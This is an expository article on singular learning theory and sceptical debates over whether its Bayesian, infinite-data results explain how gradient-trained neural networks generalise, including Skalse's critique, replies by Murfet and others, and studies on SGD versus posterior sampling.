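# Sceptical responses to singular learning theory's relevance for deep learning and alignment

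## What singular learning theory says and what was claimed for it

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of how Bayesian learning behaves, as data accumulate, in models such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings give the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it from around 2000 and set out its main theorems in a 2009 book. Since about 2020, a group around the mathematician Daniel Murfet, joined later by the researcher Jesse Hoogland, has argued that the theory can help explain why neural networks work and help make AI systems safer. Almost no critic disputes Watanabe's theorems, but critics and proponents disagree about what they show about the networks people actually train.

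### Bayesian learning over weights

A neural network computes a function that depends on many adjustable numbers, called its weights. Ordinary training looks for one good setting of the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, starts from random weights and takes many small, noisy steps that reduce the *loss*, a measure of error on the training data. Here the loss L is the average, over the n training examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer.

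A Bayesian learner starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over all possible settings of the weights. It multiplies the prior probability of each setting by exp(−nL), the probability that setting gave to the data, and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the *posterior*. Because n is in the exponent, small differences in loss have large effects as n grows. With 1,000 examples, a setting whose loss is 0.01 lower than another's gains a factor of e^10, about 22,000, relative to it. To make a prediction, the learner averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior, instead of choosing one setting. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network, so the Bayesian learner is an idealisation.

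The posterior mass of a region of weights depends on how well the settings in it fit the data and on how many settings it contains. The region's *free energy* is minus the logarithm of that mass before rescaling, so lower free energy means more mass. A region whose free energy is 5 lower than another's holds about 150 times as much mass.

### Where the classical penalty goes wrong

Classical statistics has a formula for the free energy of *regular* models. In a regular model, different parameters always give different predictions, and the loss curves upward in every direction from its lowest point. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the standard derivation. After n examples, the posterior has shrunk to a ball of radius about n^(−1/2) around the best parameters. With d parameters, the volume of that ball is proportional to n^(−d/2), so minus the logarithm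 of the volume is (d/2) log n, up to a constant. The free energy is therefore about nL + (d/2) log n, where L is the loss at the best parameters. The first term penalises poor fit, and the second adds (1/2) log n for each parameter. Statisticians use this sum, the Bayesian information criterion, to choose between models.

For a network with a million weights that sorts 60,000 images into ten classes, the penalty is about 5.5 million. Guessing, with a probability of one tenth for each class, has a total loss of only 138,000, so by this criterion the network is far worse than guessing, however well it fits the data. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) traced this absurd result to a mathematical error. The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped around its minimum, which is not true of neural networks.

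They lack it because the *parameter-function map*, which assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network computes, sends many settings to the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change the output. A ReLU neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the output either. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output.

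These redundancies are not equally important. Swapping neurons only produces separate copies of a solution, and each copy could still sit in its own bowl. Rescaling creates a flat direction, but a statistician could allow for it by deducting one parameter per neuron. Murfet conceded in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that it would be a boring technicality if there were no other redundancies. The unused neuron is more interesting because the amount of freedom depends on what the network is computing. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes the same unevenness, with some settings allowing only swaps and rescalings and others having further "hidden" symmetries. A model with redundancies of this sort is *singular*, and the count d/2 no longer measures its complexity.

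### Counting nearly optimal weights

Watanabe's replacement for d/2 comes from a volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold or RLCT. The whole number m is the *multiplicity*. When λ is small the volume shrinks slowly, which leaves plenty of nearly optimal settings even at a strict tolerance. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, offer a reading in terms of information: λ is roughly the number of extra bits it takes to pin down a solution each time one halves the allowed error.

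Suppose first that the excess loss is w1² + w2². The settings with excess loss at most ε fill a disc of radius √ε, which has area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. This is the regular case, because λ = d/2.

The next example is w1²w2², which is, up to a constant factor, the loss of a tiny network that outputs w1·w2·x and has to learn to output zero. It does this whenever either weight is zero, so the optimal settings form two crossing lines. On the square where both weights run from −1 to 1, the region where the loss is within ε of its minimum has area 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The exponent of ε gives λ = 1/2, and the logarithm gives m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the disc covers about 0.008% of the square, while the region around the cross covers 5.6%.

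The last case is a single weight w with excess loss w⁴. The values of w with excess loss at most ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4, whereas a regular model with one parameter would have λ = 1/2. The model has a single optimum and no redundancy, but the loss is unusually flat around that optimum. The second derivative there is zero, so counting curved directions would give zero effective parameters, even though moving the weight changes the loss. Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, rejects such counts as nonsensical. Murfet and colleagues propose 2λ as the effective number of parameters, which gives 2, 1 and 1/2 for the three cases.

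In singular models, λ also depends on the true function the model has to learn. In experiments on small networks, Murfet and colleagues found that λ rises as this function becomes more complicated, as one would expect if learning a more complicated function leaves less of the network unused.

### The free energy formula

From the volume to the free energy is a short step, at least informally. A setting with excess loss below 1/n loses at most a factor of e in the posterior after n examples, while much worse settings all but vanish. What survives is a volume of about V(1/n), or c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm and adding back the cost of the loss gives

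F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n.

Watanabe proved a precise version in which the remaining error stays bounded in probability as n grows. The standard theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution exactly, that the loss is analytic (locally equal to its power series), and that random fluctuations in the loss are suitably bounded. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the classical formula.

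Under these assumptions, λ also determines the Bayesian learner's expected error on new data, which is about λ/n. Error here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities lie from the true ones. Roughly, the result follows because an extra example raises the penalty from λ log n to λ log(n+1), a difference of about λ/n. With λ = 10 and 10,000 examples, the expected error is 0.001. This holds for predictions averaged over the whole posterior. Murfet and colleagues point out that for a single best-fitting setting, the error is C/n, where the constant C is generally larger than λ in singular models.

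Since λ can vary across weight space, the formula also describes a competition between regions. Suppose region A has loss 0.100 and λ = 20, and region B has loss 0.101 and λ = 10, both with m = 1. A fits slightly better, but B is simpler.

| Examples (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More posterior mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,184.2 | 1,102.1 | B |
| 100,000 | 10,230.3 | 10,215.1 | B |
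| 130,000 | 13,235.5 | 13,247.8 | A |
| 1,000,000 | 100,276.3 | 101,138.2 | A |

The odds switch from favouring B to favouring A where 0.001n = 10 log n, at about 117,000 examples. At 100,000 examples they favour B by nearly four million to one, and at 130,000 they favour A by about 200,000 to one. By analogy with physics, SLT researchers call such an abrupt change a *phase transition*. This calculation leaves out the bounded terms. If they differed by 5 between the regions, the crossing would move by roughly 5,500 examples. When two regions have exactly equal loss, the odds favour the one with the smaller λ, and more strongly as n grows. In this sense Bayesian learning in a singular model has a built-in preference for simplicity, where "simple" means a small λ, not a small number of weights.

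### From a theorem to a measurement

All this would be of little use to someone holding a trained network unless they could find λ. Exact calculation requires heavy algebraic geometry and is feasible only for small models. Lau and colleagues therefore turned to a local version. The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) is the same volume exponent, computed only in a small ball around one particular solution, such as the weights where training ended. Their estimate of it, written λ-hat, is

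λ-hat = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at the solution), with β = 1/log n.

The samples are nearby weight settings drawn from a softened posterior, in which the factor β reduces the influence of the data and an added penalty keeps the samples close to the solution. If most of these settings barely raise the loss, the estimate is low and the solution is highly degenerate. The toy cases show why the formula works. A direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 on average to nβ times the excess loss, so d such directions give d/2. A quartic direction adds 1/4. With 60,000 examples, nβ is about 5,450, so an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives a λ-hat of about 55.

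Lau and colleagues drew the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of data, as SGD does, but also adds random noise and a pull back towards the solution. Each sample takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training, so they could run the estimator on networks of up to 100 million parameters. There is a separate dispute about how far to trust the resulting estimates.

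### How the theory reached alignment, and the claims

In a 2020 paper, Murfet and colleagues invited deep learning researchers to take up Watanabe's work, which they had largely ignored. Interest from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, came later. Murfet recalled on AXRP that when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel first asked him whether SLT had anything to offer alignment, he said no. He changed his mind after reading more about the problem and watching AI capabilities advance.

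Expositions on alignment forums spread the idea. Hoogland wrote *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* as a member of the winter 2022 cohort of a training programme for alignment researchers. A series by Liam Carroll followed in June 2023, in time for a workshop on SLT for alignment. In July, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) set out a research agenda in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, and in October the nonprofit Timaeus began work on applying SLT to alignment. In 2026, Murfet, Hoogland and others from Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to found a larger nonprofit, Resolution. Its founders write that SLT cannot provide the full picture by itself, since it might show when in training to intervene but not what behaviour to aim for.

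One claim was that the theory provides tools for studying the internals of neural networks. Hoogland (2023), in *Developmental Interpretability*, described the aim as building tools to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. In one application, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, applied variants of the LLC to individual components of a small language model to track how they took on different roles during training.

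That agenda depends on a second claim, that SLT describes the course of training. If the posterior jumps between regions as data accumulate, a network trained with SGD may pass through similar stages. Murfet reported on AXRP in 2024 that language models with about three million parameters go through four or five distinct stages, most of them hard to see in the loss. He also said that there is no rigorous justification for going from Bayesian phase transitions to stages of SGD. That justification was still missing in September 2026, when Levine called the theory exact for Bayesian learning but "not directly for stochastic gradient descent" and listed the connection between the two as an open problem.

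The boldest claim concerned generalisation, the ability of a trained network to do well on data it has not seen. Large networks are flexible enough to memorise their training data and fail on everything else, but they usually don't. Hoogland's post attributed this to singularities, the points where sets of optimal weights cross or pinch, and claimed that more complex singularities produce simpler functions that generalise better. In *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, Carroll wrote that the free energy formula explains why neural networks have the capacity to generalise well. The safety organisation FAR.AI still summarises a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, by saying that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize through degeneracy in loss landscapes".

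Both forum writers included caveats. Carroll opened the series, in *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, by calling the theory's relevance to modern deep learning and alignment "still speculative", and Hoogland said his biggest source of doubt was the relation between Bayesian inference and SGD. Joar Skalse, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, disputes the step from λ to generalisation.

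## Skalse's argument that the theory does not explain generalisation

Joar Skalse had already researched generalisation in neural networks when he attended the June 2023 workshop on SLT for alignment. That November, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he argued that the theory doesn't explain why networks generalise.

### The puzzle and the objection

Skalse compares neural networks with polynomials. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 data points has about 450,000 degrees of freedom left over, so one would expect it to do badly on new points. Yet a network with 500,000 weights trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits does well on new images. Redundant weights have too small an effect to explain this, since a network can often fit correctly labelled training images and randomly labelled test images at the same time. It can therefore represent functions that fit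 the training data and fail on everything else, and these outnumber the functions that generalise. Something in the learner must favour the functions that generalise, and Skalse takes this to be an inductive bias towards simple functions.

One commenter objected that polynomials are a poor contrast to neural networks, because polynomial regression also often improves as one adds terms beyond the number needed to fit the data. If so, networks are less unusual than Skalse suggests, but one still has to explain why training either kind of model produces a good function when many others also fit the data.

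As Skalse describes it, the SLT explanation of generalisation is that weights with low λ dominate the posterior given enough data, that these weights have fewer effective parameters and so encode simpler functions, and that simpler functions tend to generalise. He rejects the step from fewer effective parameters to simpler functions. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias comes from its prior over the weights and its parameter-function map, and Watanabe's theorems hold for a very wide range of both. This range includes learners with perverse biases as well as sensible ones, so the theorems can't by themselves show which kind a neural network is.

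The theory puts the expected error at about λ/n. Skalse calls this result "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", arguing that it establishes success only relative to the learner's own implicit prior. Strictly, the theorem covers every truth the model can represent, whether or not the prior favours it, but λ can be as high as d/2, where d is the number of weights. For 500,000 weights that is 250,000, and dividing by 50,000 images gives an error of 5, more than double the 2.3 that comes from guessing among ten digits. An error of 0.05 would need a λ of about 2,500, or 1% of the maximum. The general theorem gives no reason to expect so low a value for a network learning digits, so Skalse's objection still holds.

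### Testing the polynomial example

To show that low λ and simplicity can come apart, Skalse constructed a learner with 15 weights:

f(x) = θ1x⁴ + θ2θ3x³ + θ4θ5θ6x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10x + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15

Skalse describes a learner that learns polynomials of degree up to four and satisfies the theory's assumptions. If it sees a single data point, with x = 1 and f(x) = 1, the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because the weights can move in more directions without changing the function. The learner would then prefer x⁴, the most complicated of the five, to the constant 1, which is the natural guess. He adds that the same would happen with 500,000 weights and 50,000 data points.

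Skalse gives no calculation, and one commenter insisted that the constant has by far the lowest λ. A calculation shows that both are wrong.

Suppose first that the learner sees many different inputs, with normally distributed noise, so that the data determine all five coefficients. The excess loss then behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one per coefficient. Because no weight appears in two coefficients, the values of λ add up, and so do the values of m − 1. A coefficient that should be zero and is a product of k weights contributes λ = 1/2 and m = k. The case k = 2 is the pair of crossing lines from the earlier example. A coefficient that should equal one contributes λ = 1/2 and m = 1, because none of its weights can be zero, so the optimal settings never cross.

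| Coefficient | λ and m if the truth is x⁴ | λ and m if the truth is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| θ1 | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |
| θ2θ3 | 1/2, 2 | 1/2, 2 |
| θ4θ5θ6 | 1/2, 3 | 1/2, 3 |
| θ7θ8θ9θ10 | 1/2, 4 | 1/2, 4 |
| θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15 | 1/2, 5 | 1/2, 1 |
| Whole function | 5/2, 11 | 5/2, 7 |

So λ is the same for both functions. The extra crossings affect only the multiplicity, which lowers the free energy for x⁴ by about 4 log log n relative to the constant function.

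These are also two separate learning problems, each with its own true function. With Skalse's single data point, the learner does have to choose between functions, and λ doesn't help. The data point requires only that the five coefficients sum to one. Since no other weight multiplies θ1, one can always solve for it, and the fitting weights form a smooth 14-dimensional surface with λ = 1/2 and m = 1 everywhere. Under a flat prior, more of that surface gives functions very close to x⁴ than functions very close to 1, so Skalse is right about which the learner favours. But this preference comes from how the map distributes functions over the weights, and λ doesn't measure that.

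A smaller learner makes his point properly:

f(x) = θ1³ + θ2x⁴

If the truth is the constant 1, θ1 has to be near one, where the slope of θ1³ is not close to zero, and λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the truth is x⁴, θ1 has to be near zero, where θ1³ is nearly flat. The excess loss then contains θ1⁶, which contributes only 1/6 to λ, so λ = 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. After 1,000 examples the expected error is about 0.001 for the constant and 0.00067 for x⁴. The more complicated function is easier for this learner to learn, so a low λ does not necessarily mean that the function is simple.

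Nobody builds networks that cube their weights, and Skalse likewise called his own example artificial and cherry-picked. He also wrote that low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks. But he claims that this correlation has to be brought in from outside SLT, because the theory's mathematics doesn't imply it.

### The rival account

Skalse believes the real explanation is already known and has two parts. First, simple functions take up far more of weight space than complicated ones. The chance that randomly chosen weights give a function f is very roughly 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A function that needs ten more bits is about a thousand times rarer. Second, SGD finds each function about as often as one would by sampling at random from the weights that fit the training data.

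The experimental support comes from two papers. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), the researchers trained networks on a Boolean function, which maps a string of zeros and ones to a single zero or one. They estimated how often two variants of SGD arrived at each function that fitted the data, and found frequencies close to the Bayesian probabilities, though they also discussed possible signs that SGD sometimes departs from them. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) reports a strong correlation between the SGD frequencies and the Bayesian probabilities across a range of architectures and datasets, and concludes that the parameter-function map, rather than any special property of SGD, is the main reason networks generalise. Both papers estimate the Bayesian probabilities with Gaussian processes, which approximate very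 wide networks, so they compare SGD with only an approximation of the posterior.

Skalse also notes that, in practice, changing a network's architecture, and with it the map, often has a large effect on how the network generalises, while changing the optimiser usually has a small one. He allows that one could repair the SLT answer by assuming that the map favours simple functions and that regions of low λ usually correspond to them. He thinks both assumptions are probably true, but argues that someone who makes them can explain generalisation directly, without λ.

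A commenter under the post agreed with Skalse about SLT but replied that Skalse's own account has the same gap. You can describe a function by describing the map and then specifying the region of weight space that computes the function. Specifying a region that fills 1/1,024 of the space takes about ten bits. If the map is simple, any function with a large region therefore has a short description, so no complicated function can have a large region. This argument works for every simple map, including those of polynomial models. It limits the space that complicated functions can occupy, but doesn't guarantee much space to simple ones. In Skalse's polynomial example, the constant 1 gets less space than x⁴, even though it is an extremely simple function.

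On this view, a theory of generalisation needs to explain why networks neglect fewer simple functions than other models do. Networks still neglect some, such as the commenter's example of a simple function containing a loop, which a feed-forward network can't easily express. The two papers are evidence that networks have a useful bias, which the general SLT theorems don't provide, but they don't explain why networks have more of it than polynomials do.

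### Can λ be tied to simplicity in networks?

Several replies tried to supply the missing connection. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, disputed the premise that SLT abstracts away from the map, because the learning coefficient λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map together. In the cubic learner, for example, replacing θ1³ with θ1 makes λ equal to 1 for both functions. Forré considers λ/n a very satisfying answer about Bayesian learning, and suggested that deep learning researchers want to know about something else. He is right that λ reflects the map, but the general theorems don't give its value for the maps and data of real networks, so someone still has to work that out.

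Another commenter sketched how this might work. Suppose a network three neurons wide generated the data, and a network four neurons wide has to learn them. The larger network can leave its extra neuron unused, or give it the same incoming weights as another neuron and divide the outgoing weight between the two in any proportion. This freedom lowers λ, and it disappears if the true function needs all four neurons. The sketch agrees with the small experiments by Murfet and colleagues, in which λ rose with the complexity of the true function.

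Skalse objected that this amounts to assuming that the network's bias matches the world. It does assume that small networks describe the world well. But his own account relies on a similar assumption, that most real problems have low Kolmogorov complexity, and he acknowledged that this is a claim about the world that can't be proved mathematically.

A self-described SLT enthusiast argued that the polynomial is misleading because its symmetries are the same everywhere, whereas the interesting symmetries of networks exist only at some weights. A ReLU network with one input computes a function whose graph is made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them is invisible, and it can slide along the line as far as the next joint without changing the function. Simpler functions have more of these hidden joints, so there are more ways to vary the weights without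 changing the function.

The point about networks is good, but the diagnosis of the polynomial is not quite right. The weights with θ2θ3 = c form a smooth curve when c ≠ 0 and two crossing lines when c = 0. Differences of this sort produce the multiplicities of 11 and 7. The cubic learner has no symmetries, since different weights always give different functions.

Skalse accepted that the claim is probably true of networks and repeated that it depends on how one parameterises the functions. The enthusiast agreed and raised a more ambitious idea from physics. Near a critical point, many microscopic details of a material stop mattering, and its symmetries determine how it behaves. If something similar holds for networks, most details of the parameter-function map would be irrelevant to generalisation, and the geometry of the loss would capture the relevant ones. Skalse doubted this because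 fully connected and convolutional networks generalise in noticeably different ways, as do different kinds of language model. Neither of them offered a test of the idea, which remains a hope.

### Two questions about generalisation

Murfet gave the most productive reply, separating two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all, given that classical criteria penalise every parameter. The second is why neural networks, out of all such models, generalise on the data people care about. He thinks SLT comes close to answering the first, provided that its large-data formulas and Bayesian learner are close enough to practice.

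Murfet conceded the point on the second question. An answer would have to include something specific to neural networks, and the available results were a few calculations and bounds for λ in small or simplified networks, which he described as "far from resolving" the question. It would also be hard to state precisely, because no one knows how to define the "natural" datasets on which networks do well. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism, and he later edited his post to direct readers to Murfet's comment.

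They still differ over how much SLT contributes to the second question. Murfet pointed to Watanabe's formula for the expected error of a single setting drawn from the posterior,

G ≈ L0 + (λ + ν)/n

where L0 is roughly the loss at the solution and ν, the *singular fluctuation*, measures how much the fit to the data varies across the posterior. Asking why networks have low error on natural data then becomes asking why L0, λ and ν are low. Skalse agreed that this reduction is relevant and non-trivial, but thinks that studying the parameter-function map gets closer to an answer. He was also less impressed by progress on the first question. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would give some probability to every computable hypothesis, and from that point of view a surplus of parameters was never very mysterious.

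In the same thread, Murfet defended the technical content of Hoogland's and Carroll's expositions of the theory, though he called Hoogland's title "clickbaity". He had met people at the Berkeley workshop who believed that SLT had somehow settled the second question, and he accepted that, to the extent the messaging misled people, it did the science a disservice. He saw the theory's value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse agreed that it might help there, for instance with *grokking*, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data.

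Carroll was less apologetic. Hardly anyone knew about SLT when he wrote his series, so he thought it reasonable to catch readers' attention first and add the detail later. He considers the polynomial "quite pathological" and expects λ and Kolmogorov complexity to correlate reasonably well in practice. Another participant, who said they might have misread parts of the theory, suggested that Skalse should have aimed his title at SLT's proponents, since Watanabe never made such claims about deep learning. Skalse agreed that he was not disputing the theorems. A FAR.AI page dated September 2025, nearly two years after the exchange, still makes the stronger claim that SLT explains generalisation, in its summary of a talk by Hoogland.

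### Do singularities add anything to older ideas?

If the bias towards simple functions comes from how much of weight space they take up, algebraic geometry may not be needed to explain it. *My impression of singular learning theory*, a 2023 forum post, gives an account that uses neither algebraic geometry nor an infinite-data limit. Its author treats weights as the finite-precision numbers that computers store, counts how many settings produce each function, and calls a function simple if many do. On the author's idealised picture of SGD, training favours functions that combine low loss with a high count. The author does say that the map from weights to functions must have singularities, but means only that some functions have many more settings than others. One commenter added that the idea of a map biased towards simple functions goes back to the 1990s, and that SLT's new claim is that,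 as data accumulate, the posterior gathers around the points where sets of optimal weights cross.

Another commenter illustrated the difference with the earlier example of a network that outputs θ1θ2x and should output zero. Every point on its two crossing lines of optimal weights computes the same function, so counting settings per function can't distinguish them, whereas SLT favours the crossing. The author asked why this should matter, since the predictions are identical. The best answer in the thread was that it matters if training stops early. With both weights at 0.01, the network outputs 0.0001x, but with one at 0.01 and the other at 1, it outputs 0.01x, which is a hundred times further from the target.

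In this example, the nearly optimal weights concentrate only weakly around the crossing. Suppose both weights range from −1 to 1, and consider the small square around the crossing where both are below 0.1 in absolute value. At a tolerance of 0.0001, which corresponds to about 10,000 examples, this square contains 18% of the nearly optimal weights. The share reaches 55% at a tolerance of 0.00000001, which corresponds to about 100 million examples.

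The question came up again in April 2026 under a post by the forum writer LawrenceC, *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026). The title refers to *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Zhang and colleagues, which LawrenceC says shattered learning theorists' optimism in 2016. In the comments, LawrenceC argued that a theory meant to explain large parts of deep learning should offer a clear new insight, and counted SLT among those that do. In LawrenceC's view, older theory used the wrong notion of generalisation and overlooked degeneracy in the loss. LawrenceC admitted to not having followed recent work on SLT. Dmitry, a commenter who works on a different approach, mean-field theory, replied that these insights are much older and standard, and generally have nothing to do with singularities.

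Dmitry has a strong case on degeneracy, because the 2018 paper on the parameter-function map had already offered an explanation of generalisation based on degeneracy, without using singularities. SLT's more distinctive contribution is an exact exponent where counting flat directions gives the wrong answer. For example, the optimal weights for the excess loss (w1² − w2³)² form a curve with a sharp tip. λ is 5/12 at the tip, but 1/2 everywhere else on the curve, as expected with one flat direction out of two. Ignoring constants, this difference favours the tip by a factor of n^(1/12), which is about three when n is a million examples.

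## Whether infinite-data Bayesian theorems describe finite networks trained by gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems describe a Bayesian learner whose data grow without limit while its number of weights stays fixed. People train real networks with SGD on finite data, often with more weights than examples. Critics disagree about which of these differences matters most.

### SGD and the posterior

Skalse isn't troubled by the first difference. He relies on *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, which he wrote with Chris Mingard and two other colleagues. In each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from fresh random weights, usually stopping each run as soon as the network classified every training example correctly. The tasks had two classes, so they could record the function each network learned as a string of zeros and ones representing its labels for the test inputs.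 They counted how often each string appeared to get the probability that SGD finds that function, then compared this with an estimate of the function's Bayesian probability.

The two probabilities roughly agreed for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for variants of SGD such as Adam. The Bayesian probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found the tiny fraction of functions with the highest Bayesian probabilities. Smaller differences between the two depended on settings such as the batch size.

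This is good evidence that SGD and a Bayesian learner end up with similar predictions. It is weaker evidence for SLT, because λ depends on where in weight space a solution lies. For example, predictions alone can't show whether SGD ends up at the crossing in the earlier network that outputs w1·w2·x.

Dmitry Vaintrob, who has studied λ in small networks, commented under Skalse's post that the difference between SGD and sampling from the posterior matters much more than many people realise. His example was modular addition, in which a network learns to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number. Some networks that could learn the general rule memorise the answers instead, and he saw no way to explain this without separating SGD from sampling. Skalse replied that memorising has some posterior probability too, so one would expect some runs to end there. The example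 shows a difference only if runs memorise more often than the posterior predicts, and neither of them gave a figure. Murfet said he probably sees a bigger gap between SGD and sampling than Skalse does.

Guillaume Corlouer (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, studied the weights themselves, using loss surfaces with only one or two weights. In one dimension, with a high enough learning rate, almost every run escaped from a sharp minimum to a flat one, as expected from the posterior. When both minima were flat but one was flatter, no run escaped from the less flat one during the simulation, although the posterior concentrates on the flatter one. In two dimensions, the optimal weights formed a valley with one especially degenerate point. Runs reached this point if the loss rose quadratically across the valley. If it rose more slowly, they stopped elsewhere along the valley and stayed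 there, although no barrier separated them from the point.

The cause is the noise in SGD. If the labels for the network w1·w2·x are noisy, each batch pushes w1 up or down by an amount proportional to w2, even on the line w1 = 0, where the average gradient is zero. Once w1 has moved off zero, the loss slopes towards w2 = 0, so the weights zigzag to the point where the lines w1 = 0 and w2 = 0 cross. If the network instead outputs w1²·w2²·x, the push is proportional to the slope of w1²w2², which is zero everywhere on both lines, so the weights stop moving once they reach either line.

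Corlouer's experiments refute the idea that SGD always ends up where the posterior concentrates, but they don't show how often SGD gets stuck in large networks. Large networks have many more directions in which SGD can escape, and people often stop training them before they reach a minimum.

Noise of equal strength in every direction, as in SGLD, has a different effect. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied this case in the limit of a small learning rate. For the loss w1²w2², fast jitter across either line of zero loss produces an average pull along that line towards the crossing. This pull is inversely proportional to the distance from the crossing, and the weights reach the crossing and stay there. This informal calculation gives the same pull for w1⁴w2⁴, the loss of the second network, where SGD's own noise vanishes on the lines.

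For analytic losses in general, Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion, which leads to increasingly singular sets of weights. A proof that training converges to this motion is still missing, and the method doesn't extend directly to noise shaped by the curvature of the loss, as SGD's noise is in Corlouer's models. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies SLT without addressing this difficulty. It gets from SGD to a posterior by treating the noise as uniform or fixing it at its long-run value.

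Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to connect the two more directly. They treat late training as diffusion through a porous material, where dead ends slow a particle down. In ordinary diffusion, a particle's distance from its start grows as t^(1/2), where t is the time. In their model the distance grows as t^(d_s/2λ), where the *spectral dimension* d_s measures how quickly SGD spreads through the weights it can reach. From this they derive the distribution over weights on which SGD settles within a region:

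p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/D), with D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

Here ξ is the distance over which one averages the motion. With a flat prior, the Bayesian posterior is proportional to exp(−nL), so the two distributions have the same form. But SGD's is *tempered*, meaning that its sharpness depends on how easily SGD can move around the region as well as on the amount of data.

The result applies to plain SGD with large batches and a small learning rate, late in training, in a region where λ is roughly constant. It also assumes that SGD settles, and it doesn't cover Adam. Since it is local, it doesn't determine which region a run enters.

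To test the formula, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many small networks on a toy dataset, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared the share of runs in each cluster with an SGLD estimate of the posterior. The shares nearly matched the estimate after the correction for tempering. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ by how well the distributions matched, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it in advance.

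They also found that a power law describes the movement of the weights in six language and vision models very well. This doesn't test the role of λ, because they calculate d_s by multiplying the fitted exponent by 2λ, so λ cancels out. They provide better evidence by finding that, across many networks trained on handwritten digits, average λ correlates with the total distance the weights travel.

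### Infinite data and smooth losses

Skalse is more critical of the assumption of infinite data. He thinks SLT is not needed to explain generalisation from unlimited data, because classical theory already does so for almost any learner. He cites a theorem from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning about learners that always pick a function with the lowest training error. After roughly v/ε² examples, such a learner's true error is, with high probability, within ε of the lowest the model can achieve, whatever distribution the data come from. Here v is the model's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way.

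With v = 500,000 and ε = 0.05, the theorem's bound is 200 million examples, so it can't explain why a network does well after 50,000. One commenter objected that such bounds are far too loose to explain generalisation adequately. Skalse answered that he meant only the limit of infinite data.

Even there, λ/n adds something to the PAC result. Forré pointed out that it describes the average case, while the VC dimension gives a guarantee for the worst case. If the model can represent the truth exactly, PAC bounds also shrink roughly as 1/n, so λ/n mainly improves the constant. The VC dimension is the same for every dataset, whereas λ can be much smaller when the truth is simple. However, the theorem is narrower because it covers only Bayesian learners. Skalse is right that it is unsurprising for the error to fall to zero eventually, but SLT also gives the rate at which it falls.

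Skalse also doubts that the posterior of a real network concentrates where sets of optimal weights cross, because this result depends on an analytic loss as well as on infinite data. His counterexample is the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero on the same two crossing lines as x²y² but has sharp creases, so it is not analytic. He argues that a random walk on this surface would spend most of its time away from the origin, where the lines cross.

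A calculation on the square where both weights, x and y, run from −1 to 1 shows this. About 10% of the points where min(|x|, |y|) is below 10⁻⁶ lie within 0.1 of the origin in both coordinates. The strip of good weights around each line has the same width everywhere, so the share stays at about 10% as the tolerance shrinks. For x²y², the strips widen towards the origin, and about 69% of the points where |xy| is below 10⁻⁶ lie in that region.

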